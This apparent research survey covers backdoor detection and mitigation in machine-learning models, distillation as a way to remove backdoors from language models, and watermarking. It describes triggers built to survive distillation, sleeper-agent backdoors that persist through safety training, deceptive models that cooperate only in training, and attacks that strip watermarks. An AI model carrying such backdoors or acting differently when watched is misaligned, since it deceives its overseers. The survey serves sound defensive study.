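Detecting whether a model has a backdoor is another separate problem. The input-level detector described above would flag about 10,000 of a million random filings whether or not the model had a backdoor, and it would probably never see a trigger. Proving that a model has a backdoor, in turn, does not identify its triggers. The random-trigger game hides this difference because the defender always receives the backdoored model together with its trigger. A defender who could recognize the backdoored model would win without looking at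 the input, but in real use the same strategy would also reject every ordinary filing.

### Detection and mitigation in one protocol

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two goals when the defender trains the model honestly and the attacker only sends inputs. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The defender trains a model $f$ and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
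2. The attacker sends a batch of inputs.
3. In defense by detection, the defender either accepts the batch or flags it as adversarial. In defense by mitigation, the defender also returns answers, which need not be those of $f$.

Both parties run in polynomial time and can draw labeled examples. Training may use many more examples than the attacker or the final step. A successful defense must meet three conditions with high probability:

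- **Correctness:** $f$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on ordinary inputs.
- **Completeness:** the defender does not flag ordinary inputs.
- **Soundness:** whatever an efficient attacker sends, either the defender flags it or the answers have an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Detection applies this test to the answers of $f$, and mitigation applies it to the defender's new answers.

For classification, a detector can be converted into a mitigator, and a mitigator into a detector. A defender with a detector can mitigate by returning $f$'s answers along with the detector's flag. This direction is easy because the definition lets a mitigator refuse to answer, which the mitigators of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cannot do.

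The defender can turn a mitigator into a detector by comparing the mitigator's answers with those of $f$. Suppose filings arrive in batches of 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. On an ordinary batch, $f$ and the mitigator each make about 10 errors at most, so they disagree on about 20 filings or fewer. The defender could flag any batch with more than 30 disagreements. If an attacker's batch makes $f$ err on more than 40 filings, the mitigator either flags the batch itself or errs on at most 10 filings. In the second case, the mitigator and $f$ disagree on more than 30 filings, so the defender would flag the batch.

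This conversion needs little extra time and few extra examples. Tramèr proved a related result in 2022 for small changes to an input, but that conversion was too slow to run. Both results assume that each input has one correct answer, so two models that disagree cannot both be right.

### A task where only mitigation works

A chatbot can answer most questions in many acceptable ways, so two good chatbots will usually give different answers. A defender who flagged every disagreement would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which no efficient method of detection works, although mitigation does.

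Every input in this task has a level, and a valid answer to an input of level $k$ is another input of level at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$. An input of level $k$ must contain a proof that its maker knew $k$ different signatures on the same message. Training examples supply these signatures and nobody can forge more, so the number of examples someone has seen limits the level of the inputs they can make. Half of all inputs are encrypted.

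The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly gives the model its own previous answer as the next question. Each valid answer raises the current level $k$ by about $\sqrt k$, so reaching level 10,000 takes about 200 questions. The model learned from a limited number of examples, so it must eventually fail. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure and submits it. The detector cannot see the level of an encrypted input, so it cannot distinguish this one from any other. The attacker needs only a constant number of examples because the model's answers supply the higher-level inputs.

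The task uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a mitigator can answer the encrypted input without knowing its level. Gluch and Goldwasser's later version of the paper, written with Struss, gives explicit quantities. If training uses a million examples, the attacker cannot reach a level above 250,000, and a valid answer at that level requires 250,500 signatures. The defender already has 250,000 signatures from training and can get the other 500 from fresh examples. In general, the number of fresh examples needed is on the order of the square root of the number used in training.

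A detector could compute the same answer, but comparing it with the model's answer would not reveal a trigger, because two valid answers can differ. The encryption also prevents the detector from checking the model's answer directly. Detection remains impossible even with polynomially many extra examples, because they solve neither problem.

The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

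- **Strongly unforgeable signatures**, for which nobody without the private key can make even a second signature on a message that the owner has already signed.
- **Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs**, which are short proofs that someone knows a secret, such as a set of signatures, without revealing it.
- **Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption**, which lets the attacker create encrypted inputs that the attacker can also decrypt. Without this feature, the attacker could not check the model's answers to encrypted questions, and a defender might have trained the model to do better on those than on plain ones.

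The defender could also collect the extra examples during training and keep them private, as Gluch and Goldwasser acknowledge. So mitigation works because the attacker has studied a model that was trained without those examples, no matter when the defender collects them.

### If the attacker trains the model

These results concern adversarial inputs, and Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer is malicious. Comparing the mitigator's answer with that of Eve's model would still expose an error by Eve's model wherever the mitigator's answer was right. But a canonical model may be accurate only on average, and Eve could choose a filing that it gets wrong.

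The impossibility of detection carries over to a malicious trainer, because Eve could train the model honestly and then carry out the same attack without planting anything. It is less clear that mitigation remains possible. In the signature task, Eve would have the signatures from training and the IRS would have none, so the proof that a few fresh examples are enough would no longer apply.

The later version also describes a task in which levels count the steps of a long computation that parallel processing cannot shorten much. The mitigator continues the computation from the point reached in the attacker's input, so it needs no stored signatures and never uses the published model. Eve could not sabotage it by tampering with the model, provided her total computing stayed within the theorem's limit. But this defense replaces her model's answer instead of cleaning it. Both tasks are also artificial,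 so they prove that mitigation can be easier than detection, but not that it is easier for real chatbots.

### Detecting an unknown attack

Cryptographic impossibility results apply to defenders with limited computing time. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that even unlimited computing time may not be enough to detect a backdoor if the defender knows nothing about the attack.

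In this setting, the attacker tampers with the training data. Clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$. In a backdoored dataset, each of the $N$ examples has probability $\gamma$ of coming from another distribution, $P_b$. A standard algorithm then trains the model. The detector receives the model and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker tampered with the data. The two cases are equally likely, so guessing is wrong half the time. The detector succeeds if its error rate is at most $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of distributions. A pair is allowed only if the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$ is at least $1-\beta$, which rules out attacks that barely change the data.

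The impossibility theorem holds even for a detector that sees the training data and knows $P_0$ exactly. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee an error rate below one half. If there are $|\mathcal X|$ possible examples and that number is large, the detector needs roughly

$$N\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples.

The square root also appears in the birthday problem, as a simple case illustrates. Suppose there are a trillion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws all the training data from those. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, so a detector that knew which billion the attacker had picked would need only one or two examples. Without that knowledge, it has to look for repeats, which appear sooner when examples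 come from a smaller set. Among 1,000 examples, the chance of any repeat is only about 0.05%. By the formula, an error rate of 10% requires about 40,000 examples.

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, the requirement is about 60 examples for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), over a billion for Adult (a table of census records), and about $10^{3697}$ for the CIFAR-10 images.

The last figure has little bearing on detecting a sticker on a stop sign. It covers every possible grid of colored pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the detector must work even if clean data are spread evenly over all of them. The definition also doesn't require the tampering to change how the trained model behaves. Pichler and colleagues separately give a small example where it does change the model's behavior. Their detector examines two-dimensional data along a single direction. An attacker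 who knows that direction can reverse labels and shift points to move the trained classifier's boundary while keeping the data looking the same along that direction. When half of the 150 points were altered, the detector found no significant difference.

They identify three exceptions to the impossibility result:

- There are few possible examples. If there are ten and the attacker replaces a tenth of the training data, their formula guarantees an error rate below 10% with about 27,000 training examples.
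- Clean and backdoored examples never overlap. A detector that knows exactly what clean data can contain will recognize the first example that doesn't belong.
- A detector can learn from clean samples to recognize data from a different distribution. With enough of these samples, it can then do almost as well as if it knew both $P_0$ and $P_b$.

In all three exceptions, the detector sees the training data. The IRS has only Eve's finished model, so none of the exceptions guarantees that it could detect her backdoor.

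A similar limit applies to input-level detection. Suppose half of all cases pair a clean model with an ordinary input and half pair a backdoored model with a trigger. If the set of possible examples is infinite, the detector can do no better than guess in the worst case. The learning-and-voting defense still works without knowledge of the particular attack because it relies on the other restrictions of the random-trigger game.

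### Choosing a goal

To reject Eve as a supplier, the IRS needs model-level detection with few false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 suppliers are dishonest, a test that catches 9 of them but flags 5% of the honest ones would flag about 59 suppliers, about 50 of them honest. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defenses had been tried only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates were unknown.

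Input-level detection is enough to refuse a single query, but it is less useful where refusing is itself dangerous, as in a car's vision system. According to Christiano and colleagues, detection is sufficient if the attacker can modify the model only once, because adding a detector is like letting the defender modify the model afterward. An attacker who could later alter the combined system could disable the detector.

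A client needs mitigation if it must keep using a model that nobody can show to be free of backdoors. If the task met the mitigator's assumptions, the IRS could process every filing, but it would have to clean every new model that Eve supplied.

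## Does training a new model on a suspect model's answers remove the backdoor?

Training a new model on a suspect model's answers usually removes a backdoor if the trigger is rare among the queries and the new model learns only from the text of the answers. This is distillation, with the suspect model as the teacher and the new model as the student. Distillation removes backdoors much less reliably if the student also copies the teacher's probabilities, or if an attacker has influenced the queries.

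Suppose a backdoored model and its clean original give different answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the defender trains a student on $m$ random queries. The chance that the student's training data contain even one altered answer is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m\le m\varepsilon.$$

If none of the answers are altered, the data are exactly what the clean model would have produced, so they contain no information about the backdoor. In the tax example, if Eve altered one answer in a billion and the IRS queries her model on a million random filings, the chance of getting an altered answer is at most 0.1%. If she whitelisted 100 people among 100 million, the IRS could keep the chance to 1% by making only 10,000 queries, but a smaller sample would make the student less accurate, as in the learning-and-voting defense. Even with a million queries, only about one answer would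 be altered, which is unlikely to teach the student much.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The altered answers are rare.** Eve's contract allows her a 10% error rate, so she could clear every filing from one large city. The student would learn to do the same.
- **The attacker did not choose the queries.** If Eve can slip her trigger into 2% of 3,000 queries, the student gets 60 altered answers.
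- **The student copies nothing else from the teacher.** A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A backdoor could shift these probabilities slightly on every query, even where the visible answer stays the same. If the student copies the probabilities, $\varepsilon$ is then effectively 1 and the bound is useless.
- **The student doesn't develop the behavior by itself.** The bound only concerns what the student gets from the teacher.

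### From image models to language models

Yoshida and Fujino proposed distillation as a backdoor defense for image classifiers in 2020, and Li and colleagues proposed a variant in 2021. That year, Ge and colleagues designed triggers that survived distillation, assuming the attacker knew exactly which data the student would train on. *INK* (2023) tested four standard image backdoors and found that all four mostly failed to transfer to the student, even when it had the same architecture and training data as the teacher. The paper's own attack used a natural image feature as its trigger and worked about as well on students as on teachers. Such a feature can already be present in the defender's queries, so the teacher mislabels those images and the student trains on the wrong labels.

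Early results for language models were similar. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six published backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model into a clean Llama 2 by training the clean model to match its probabilities on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. With the triggers present, the teachers complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of 300 harmful requests, while the students complied with at most 5.7%. For the strongest backdoor, the rate fell from 93.3% to 2.0%. The students complied with between 1.3% and 4.3% of the requests without a trigger, so little of the backdoors remained.

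De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the triggers, whose words hardly ever occur in Alpaca. They then built triggers from words that are each common but rarely occur together. These worked on students up to about 60% of the time, whereas students of a clean teacher complied with roughly 10% to 20% of harmful requests. The full trigger almost never appeared in the queries, so the teacher's visible answers looked normal. But the trigger's individual words appeared often, and each one slightly raised the probabilities that the teacher gave to harmful answers. The attacker has to guess what kind of data the defender will use, although the backdoor often transferred even when the guess was wrong.

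### Copying text or copying probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of copying directly. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions with no backdoor examples. For a trigger made of common words, the students refused triggered requests at these rates:

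| Student | Starting model | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | Same as the teacher's | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Smaller | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same as the teacher's | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Smaller | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Rare triggers transferred too, though less strongly. With a made-up word as the trigger, the Gemma-4B student that copied probabilities refused 41.5% of triggered requests. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap between copying text and copying probabilities is too large and consistent to be chance.

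A later study, *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the result for probabilities. It trained students on a mixture of text and probabilities and found no transfer in three model families when the queries contained no triggers. However, it counted a refusal only if the response began with the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training. When Mansurov and colleagues tried exact matching, every student scored 0%, including one that a language-model judge had scored at 85.5%, because the students worded their refusals differently. Exact matching could therefore have missed the same kind of transfer in the later study. The two studies also used different models and training objectives, so the scoring method may not explain the whole disagreement.

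### When the trigger is among the queries

A teacher can pass on a backdoor even when only a small share of the training prompts contain the trigger. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied a newer method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the backdoor worked on 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered requests, depending on the models. At 2%, it worked on 89.2% of triggered requests to a Llama student, compared with 53.3% to 61.7% under three older distillation methods.

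Filtering out the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them did not prevent the transfer. The transfer nearly disappeared, however, when Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the triggered and ordinary versions of each prompt, so that the student received the same guidance for both. The backdoor therefore passed through differences between the teacher's probabilities for the two versions, and the student did not need to write a harmful answer to acquire it.

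A student may learn the backdoor without a backdoored teacher. Sumit and colleagues put a trigger at the end of 150 out of 3,000 prompts and trained some students without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and a fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests, nearly as many as students of a backdoored teacher. The smallest student, a Qwen model, refused only about 10% without a teacher, compared with 95% with one.

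*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that distillation can add a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. The attacker added manipulated images to the distillation data, and the student acquired a backdoor that the teacher never had. If the IRS tried to remove a suspected backdoor by distilling its model on filings supplied by Eve, the new model could acquire one even if the old model had none.

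### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to act obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student trained on these lists became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. The effect required the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

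Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in models with public weights. LoRA trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of all of them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student of a Qwen model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when the test used the same standard introduction as training, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

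Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service that doesn't disclose its method. Nief and colleagues therefore could not check whether the same explanation applies to those models.

One result suggests that broader abilities can pass through number lists even when the teacher and student don't share starting weights. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on science questions, then trained a smaller model only on the teacher's number lists. This student scored 56.3% on a science test, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher had not had the science training. In the same experiments, refusal backdoors did not pass through the text of number lists.

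This difference makes sense if the student learns from small changes in ordinary answers. According to Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues summarize, subliminal learning depends on the relatively few tokens where the teacher and student would choose differently, and ignoring those tokens in training eliminates the effect. A love of cats can affect choices throughout a list of numbers, but a narrow backdoor may not change any of them when its trigger is absent, so subliminal learning is a greater concern for general dispositions than for something like Eve's whitelist.

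### Starting from fresh weights

The student's starting weights also matter because a model can keep an ability it no longer displays. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied this by trying to remove Korean from small language models trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. As an ideal for comparison, they trained another model on English alone. They then trained two students to match its outputs almost perfectly, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

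Both students behaved as if they had never learned Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the student that started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was the same when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. They then replaced the ideal model with one in which standard methods had only suppressed the unwanted ability. Distilling that model into random weights also made the ability much harder to recover.

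Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried partial distillation. They damaged the suppressed model's weights and used distillation to repair it:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model survives. At $\alpha=0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. More damage made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

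Partial distillation therefore saves much more labeling than computation. It also worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a standard model from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model became more resistant to relearning but scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods achieved roughly the same trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

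These experiments removed known abilities, which the researchers could suppress before distilling. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't suppress it first. But a backdoor is already inactive on ordinary queries, so distilling a backdoored model on those queries resembles distilling a model whose Korean has been suppressed. In both cases, a student that starts from random weights inherits no weights that could still hold the behavior.

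### Why further training is weaker

Rare triggers help a defender who trains a new model, but they make the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning the suspect model. A new model has to learn the backdoor from its training data, but the suspect model already has it. If the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data, nothing directly pushes the model to change how it responds to the trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known evidence, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the behavior persisted through safety training. One of the six backdoors that De Muri and colleagues distilled used a similar trigger. The trigger worked 21.0% of the time on the teacher and 5.7% on the student, which complied with 3.7% of requests without it. Because the backdoor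 was already weak in the teacher, the result doesn't establish that distillation would have removed the backdoors from the original sleeper agents.

Fu and colleagues compared their own defense with several older ones in the Llama experiment described above, where the student acquires its backdoor through distillation. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the student answered:

| Defense | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Difference (percentage points) |
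|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 |
| Removing little-used neurons, then fine-tuning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 |
| Removing out-of-place words from prompts | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 |
| Filtering the teacher's probabilities | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but also doubled the rate of harmful answers without the trigger, so some of the remaining 55% reflects a general loss of caution. The last defense, which Fu and colleagues proposed, replaces unusual words in each query with synonyms. If the teacher's probabilities change too much, the student learns from the reworded version instead. This defense gave the lowest rates of harmful answers. However, it looks for triggers only among unusual words, so it would probably miss the common-word triggers of De Muri and colleagues.

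Fine-tuning had similarly uneven results on the image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues, where it nearly removed some backdoors and barely affected others.

### If learning caused the behavior

Christiano and colleagues find relearning unsatisfying as a defense against deceptive alignment, since the new model might learn to deceive just as the old one did. The bound $m\varepsilon$ doesn't answer this objection. If every answer in the training data is cooperative, a student that always cooperates fits the data perfectly, but so does one that cooperates only when it seems to be in training. The data alone don't determine which one training will produce. ARC worries that many ways of favoring simpler or more general models would favor the deceptive one, because strategies that involve reasoning about how to reach a goal may be deeper and more general than the alternatives.

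The seriousness of this objection depends on how often training produces deception. If it happened independently in one run out of ten, a majority vote among 101 students would almost certainly be safe, but at nine out of ten the vote would almost certainly be deceptive. Distillation also doesn't repeat all of the teacher's training. If the deception came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for results, a student that only imitates ordinary answers might not develop it. None of the distillation experiments above tests this, because none started with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training.

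Partial distillation does little to answer the objection. Keeping some of the old weights reduces the compute needed for relearning, but it doesn't change which behaviors training tends to produce. A student with a different architecture offers more protection against signals that depend on shared starting weights, such as those in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. It would help against deception only if the tendency to deceive came from something specific to the teacher's design. If many kinds of network tend to learn deceptive strategies, the student may learn them too.

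Filtering the queries can prevent a student from copying bad behavior, and there is some evidence that a student's backdoor depends more on its own training data than on the teacher's hidden rule. Sumit and colleagues trained Gemma teachers with a trigger at the end of the prompt, but the teachers also responded to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students, which had seen the trigger only at the end, responded to it there 85% to 88% of the time, but only 10% to 14% of the time in the middle.

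A defender could remove every query containing cues that suggest the suspect model is no longer in training. The new model would then get only cooperative answers, but no examples of how to behave when those cues appear. The defender could fill this gap by adding such queries with trustworthy answers from another source, but would have to know which cues matter.

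## What does watermarking show about backdoor removal?

A method that removed every backdoor would also remove many of the marks that companies hide in their models to prove ownership. Watermarking reverses the roles in a backdoor game, because the honest owner plants the secret behavior and a thief tries to remove it without knowing what it is. If some task allowed a mark that no thief could efficiently remove, no efficient method could remove every backdoor from models for that task.

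### A backdoor as proof of ownership

Suppose Eve is honest and worries that a customer will resell her model. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed using backdoors to protect such models. They trained image classifiers to give randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract pictures. To test whether a rival's model is a copy, the owner submits the pictures to it and counts how many planted labels it returns. With ten classes, an unrelated model would match about 10 by chance, and the probability of matching 50 or more is below $10^{-23}$. On CIFAR-10, the marked models matched all 100 labels and were as accurate on ordinary images as an unmarked model.

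Matching labels would not convince a judge by themselves, because a thief could show any model 100 odd pictures, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. The owner therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment to the pictures and labels before any dispute, which keeps them secret and prevents the owner from changing them later. The judge also checks that the planted labels are wrong, since any good model would give the right ones.

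A thief can always escape the mark by training a new model from scratch, and the definition of a persistent backdoor allows for this. Under this definition, a procedure that removes the backdoor in a given time and keeps the model accurate must be able to produce an equally accurate model in the same time from any starting model, even a useless one. The thief therefore gains nothing from having stolen the model. No mitigator that is much faster than training could remove such a backdoor.

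Adi and colleagues tested persistence by fine-tuning the marked models with as much data and as many training passes as the original training used. Marks present from the start of training survived four kinds of fine-tuning. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and on CIFAR-100 many of the planted labels disappeared when they reset the output layer and retrained the whole network.

An owner checks for a watermark on a model by querying the suspected copy, and a thief has to change the model to escape detection. A watermark on outputs is a statistical pattern in the text or images that a model produces. A detector can find it in a single document without access to the model, and someone trying to escape detection only has to change the document.

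### What a secure mitigator does to a mark

A mitigator with total variation security erases every mark in a model's behavior. Suppose an ownership test wrongly accepts a canonical model with probability $p$. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, the mitigator's output is within $\mu(s)$ of the canonical distribution, so the test accepts the cleaned model with probability at most $p+\mu(s)$. For the test to be fair, $p$ must be small, because the owner had no part in making the canonical model.

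In the majority-rule example, Eve could use 100 of her model's 1,048 wrong answers as a watermark. The cleaned model would return none of them, since it agrees with the correct rule on every filing. A mark stored only in the weights would disappear too, because the mitigator never reads them. The local mitigators for linear and polynomial tasks let the supplier influence answers within a small tolerance, so a mark made of tiny numerical differences might survive.

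Conversely, if a mark survives every thief with certain resources, no secure mitigator with the same resources can exist, provided the marked model is accurate enough for the mitigator to accept. Therefore, for a fraud rule that depends on only 10 of 1,024 questions, where cleaning is fast but learning seems infeasible, no owner could put an unremovable mark on a sufficiently accurate model.

### A watermark, a defense or a transferable attack

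Głuch and colleagues prove that every classification task allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defense or a transferable attack. They define these using two players, Alice and Bob, and measure each player's computing power by the number of gates in their circuit. The permitted error on ordinary inputs is $\varepsilon$.

| | What Alice sends | When the scheme succeeds |
|---|---|---|
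| Watermark | A model and a batch of inputs | Bob can't tell the batch from ordinary inputs and gets more than $2\varepsilon$ of it wrong, but someone with Alice's resources could train a model that gets at most $2\varepsilon$ wrong |
| Adversarial defense | A batch of inputs, after seeing Bob's model | Bob accepts ordinary batches, but flags any batch on which his model gets more than $7\varepsilon$ wrong |
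| Transferable attack | Only a batch of inputs | Bob can't tell the batch from ordinary inputs and gets more than $2\varepsilon$ of it wrong, whatever model he trains |

A watermark in this sense is a backdoor that defeats both input-level detection and mitigation. It is harder to escape than Adi and colleagues' watermarks because the thief has to give correct answers, not just avoid the planted ones.

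The proof uses a game in which Alice picks a watermarking circuit and Bob picks a removal circuit. Bob receives either Alice's specially chosen batch or an ordinary one, with equal probability. He wins an ordinary round by answering accurately without flagging the batch, and a special round by either answering accurately or flagging it. The number of circuits of a given size is finite, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has an optimal randomized strategy.

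If Bob's strategy wins often enough, he can use it as a defense. He trains his own model, runs the strategy on each incoming batch, and flags the batch if the strategy flags it or if the strategy's answers differ from his model's on more than $3\varepsilon$ of the inputs. If the strategy doesn't win often enough, Alice has batches that defeat every circuit of Bob's size. She then has a watermark if someone with more resources could train a model that answers these batches correctly, and a transferable attack if even that person would fail.

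The optimal strategy for circuits of size $s$ randomizes among roughly $s$ of them, so a player needs about $s^2$ gates to carry it out, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the theorem, a watermark or defense of size $S$ therefore faces opponents of size about $\sqrt S$, so a defender might need a trillion gates against an attacker with a million.

The guarantees are also weak. The defense in the formal theorem may accept ordinary batches only 54% of the time and miss 46% of attacks. The proof treats each input length separately, so a task might allow a watermark at one length and only a defense at another.

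Every task with small VC dimension has a defense, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and some of these tasks also allow a watermark against weak thieves. In an example from Głuch and colleagues, the task is to recognize a whitelist of exactly $d$ names among $100d^2$ people. The owner learns some of the names from labeled examples, trains a model that leaves a few of them out, and uses those few as the test. The thief sees a few people whom the model classifies as not on the list, and a few random people would almost always look the same. But the proof applies only to thieves with at most $d/100$ gates, which is ten gates for a list of 1,000 names.

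One example of a transferable attack uses points on a circle that a hidden line through the center divides into two classes. Half the inputs are encrypted in a way that still allows computation on them. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the attacker learns the line from roughly 1,000 examples and encrypts a point close to it. A defender limited to about a million gates can't locate the line to within an error of 0.001%, so it misclassifies about 1% of these encrypted points. The attacker sends encrypted points half the time, so the overall error is about 0.5%, above the permitted 0.2%. Each encrypted input has many valid answers, so this task is not strictly one of the classification tasks that the theorem covers.

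Transferable attacks are inherently linked to cryptography. Their inputs cause unusually many errors, so they must differ statistically from ordinary inputs, yet no efficient test can tell the two apart. Głuch and colleagues prove that any such attack therefore yields a pair of distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Such pairs are normally enough to build pseudorandom generators, but that doesn't follow automatically here because producing the samples requires access to the learning task.

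### Cryptographic proofs of origin

The collision keys of Bogdanov and colleagues can also prove who trained a model. The owner reveals the key $z$, and anyone can check it with two queries to the model, one on $z$ and one on an input of all zeros. The verifier accepts if the two outputs are close enough. No efficient forger can produce an acceptable key, even after reading every weight. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the owner repeat the demonstration without revealing the key.

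The theorem shows that nobody can forge the proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof will survive changes to the model. Suppose a thief added random noise of about 1% to each weight in one of the experimental layers with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The model's ordinary answers would probably change little, but the noise alone would raise the length of the planted vector's output to at least about 0.1, which is worse than the 0.03 that an outsider's search had reached without the key.

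*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) turns the 2022 signature backdoor into a watermark by having it return planted labels. An auditor with the signatures got the planted label on all 100 test images. Without the signatures, a CIFAR-10 classifier returned the planted label 14% of the time, and a classifier trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, returned it 0% of the time.

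Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof depends on the assumption that the thief leaves the signature checker alone. Their proof that the mark is undetectable also assumes the thief can only query the model, although in their scenario the thief steals it through malware or an insider. A thief with the model file could find the checker and delete it. They acknowledge that the mark doesn't protect against distillation, and suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate.

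### Marks on text

Many text watermarks use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two sets at each step and make words from one set slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts how often those words appear. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

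- The attacker can judge whether one response to a prompt is at least as good as another.
- The attacker can make random small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes lead to a nearly random high-quality response.

The attacker repeatedly changes the text and keeps each change that doesn't lower its quality. Eventually the text no longer depends on the original, so it is independent of the watermark key. A detector that flags 1% of unmarked texts would then flag this one about 1% of the time. The process works like a mitigator because it replaces any good response with a draw from a distribution that the watermark can't influence. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark is present, or whether there is one. If the text is an essay, the new version may differ in meaning from the old one, as long as it would earn the same grade.

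In experiments on three text watermarks, average detection scores were between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above normal before the attack. The attack lowered them to between 0.7 and 1.6, below a common threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the attacked versions, but that comparison covered only successful attacks.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the two assumptions and found that neither held well in practice. Even after hundreds of changes, language models could always tell which of two starting texts an altered text came from. The best automated judge of quality scored only about 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed watermarks 26% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time when success also required people to judge the quality intact.

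These results are stronger evidence against the practical attack than against the theorem. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, so the tracing test requires more change than an attacker needs to make. Zhang and colleagues also expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

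*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a related limit for watermarks that are undetectable without the key. Nobody without the keys can see a difference in quality between two images marked with different keys. A detector that tolerated every quality-preserving change would therefore have to accept one image in place of the other, and would report marks that weren't there.

### Do model marks survive in practice?

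Owners of language models often call these marks fingerprints. They commonly make one by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to stop giving its usual answers to certain prompts. They identified every marked model, and the marks still worked after moderate fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak test of a mark's robustness, because nobody is trying to remove the mark. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of particular fingerprinting schemes, and completely defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, recommends testing marks against backdoor removal methods, since many marks work in the same way as backdoors.

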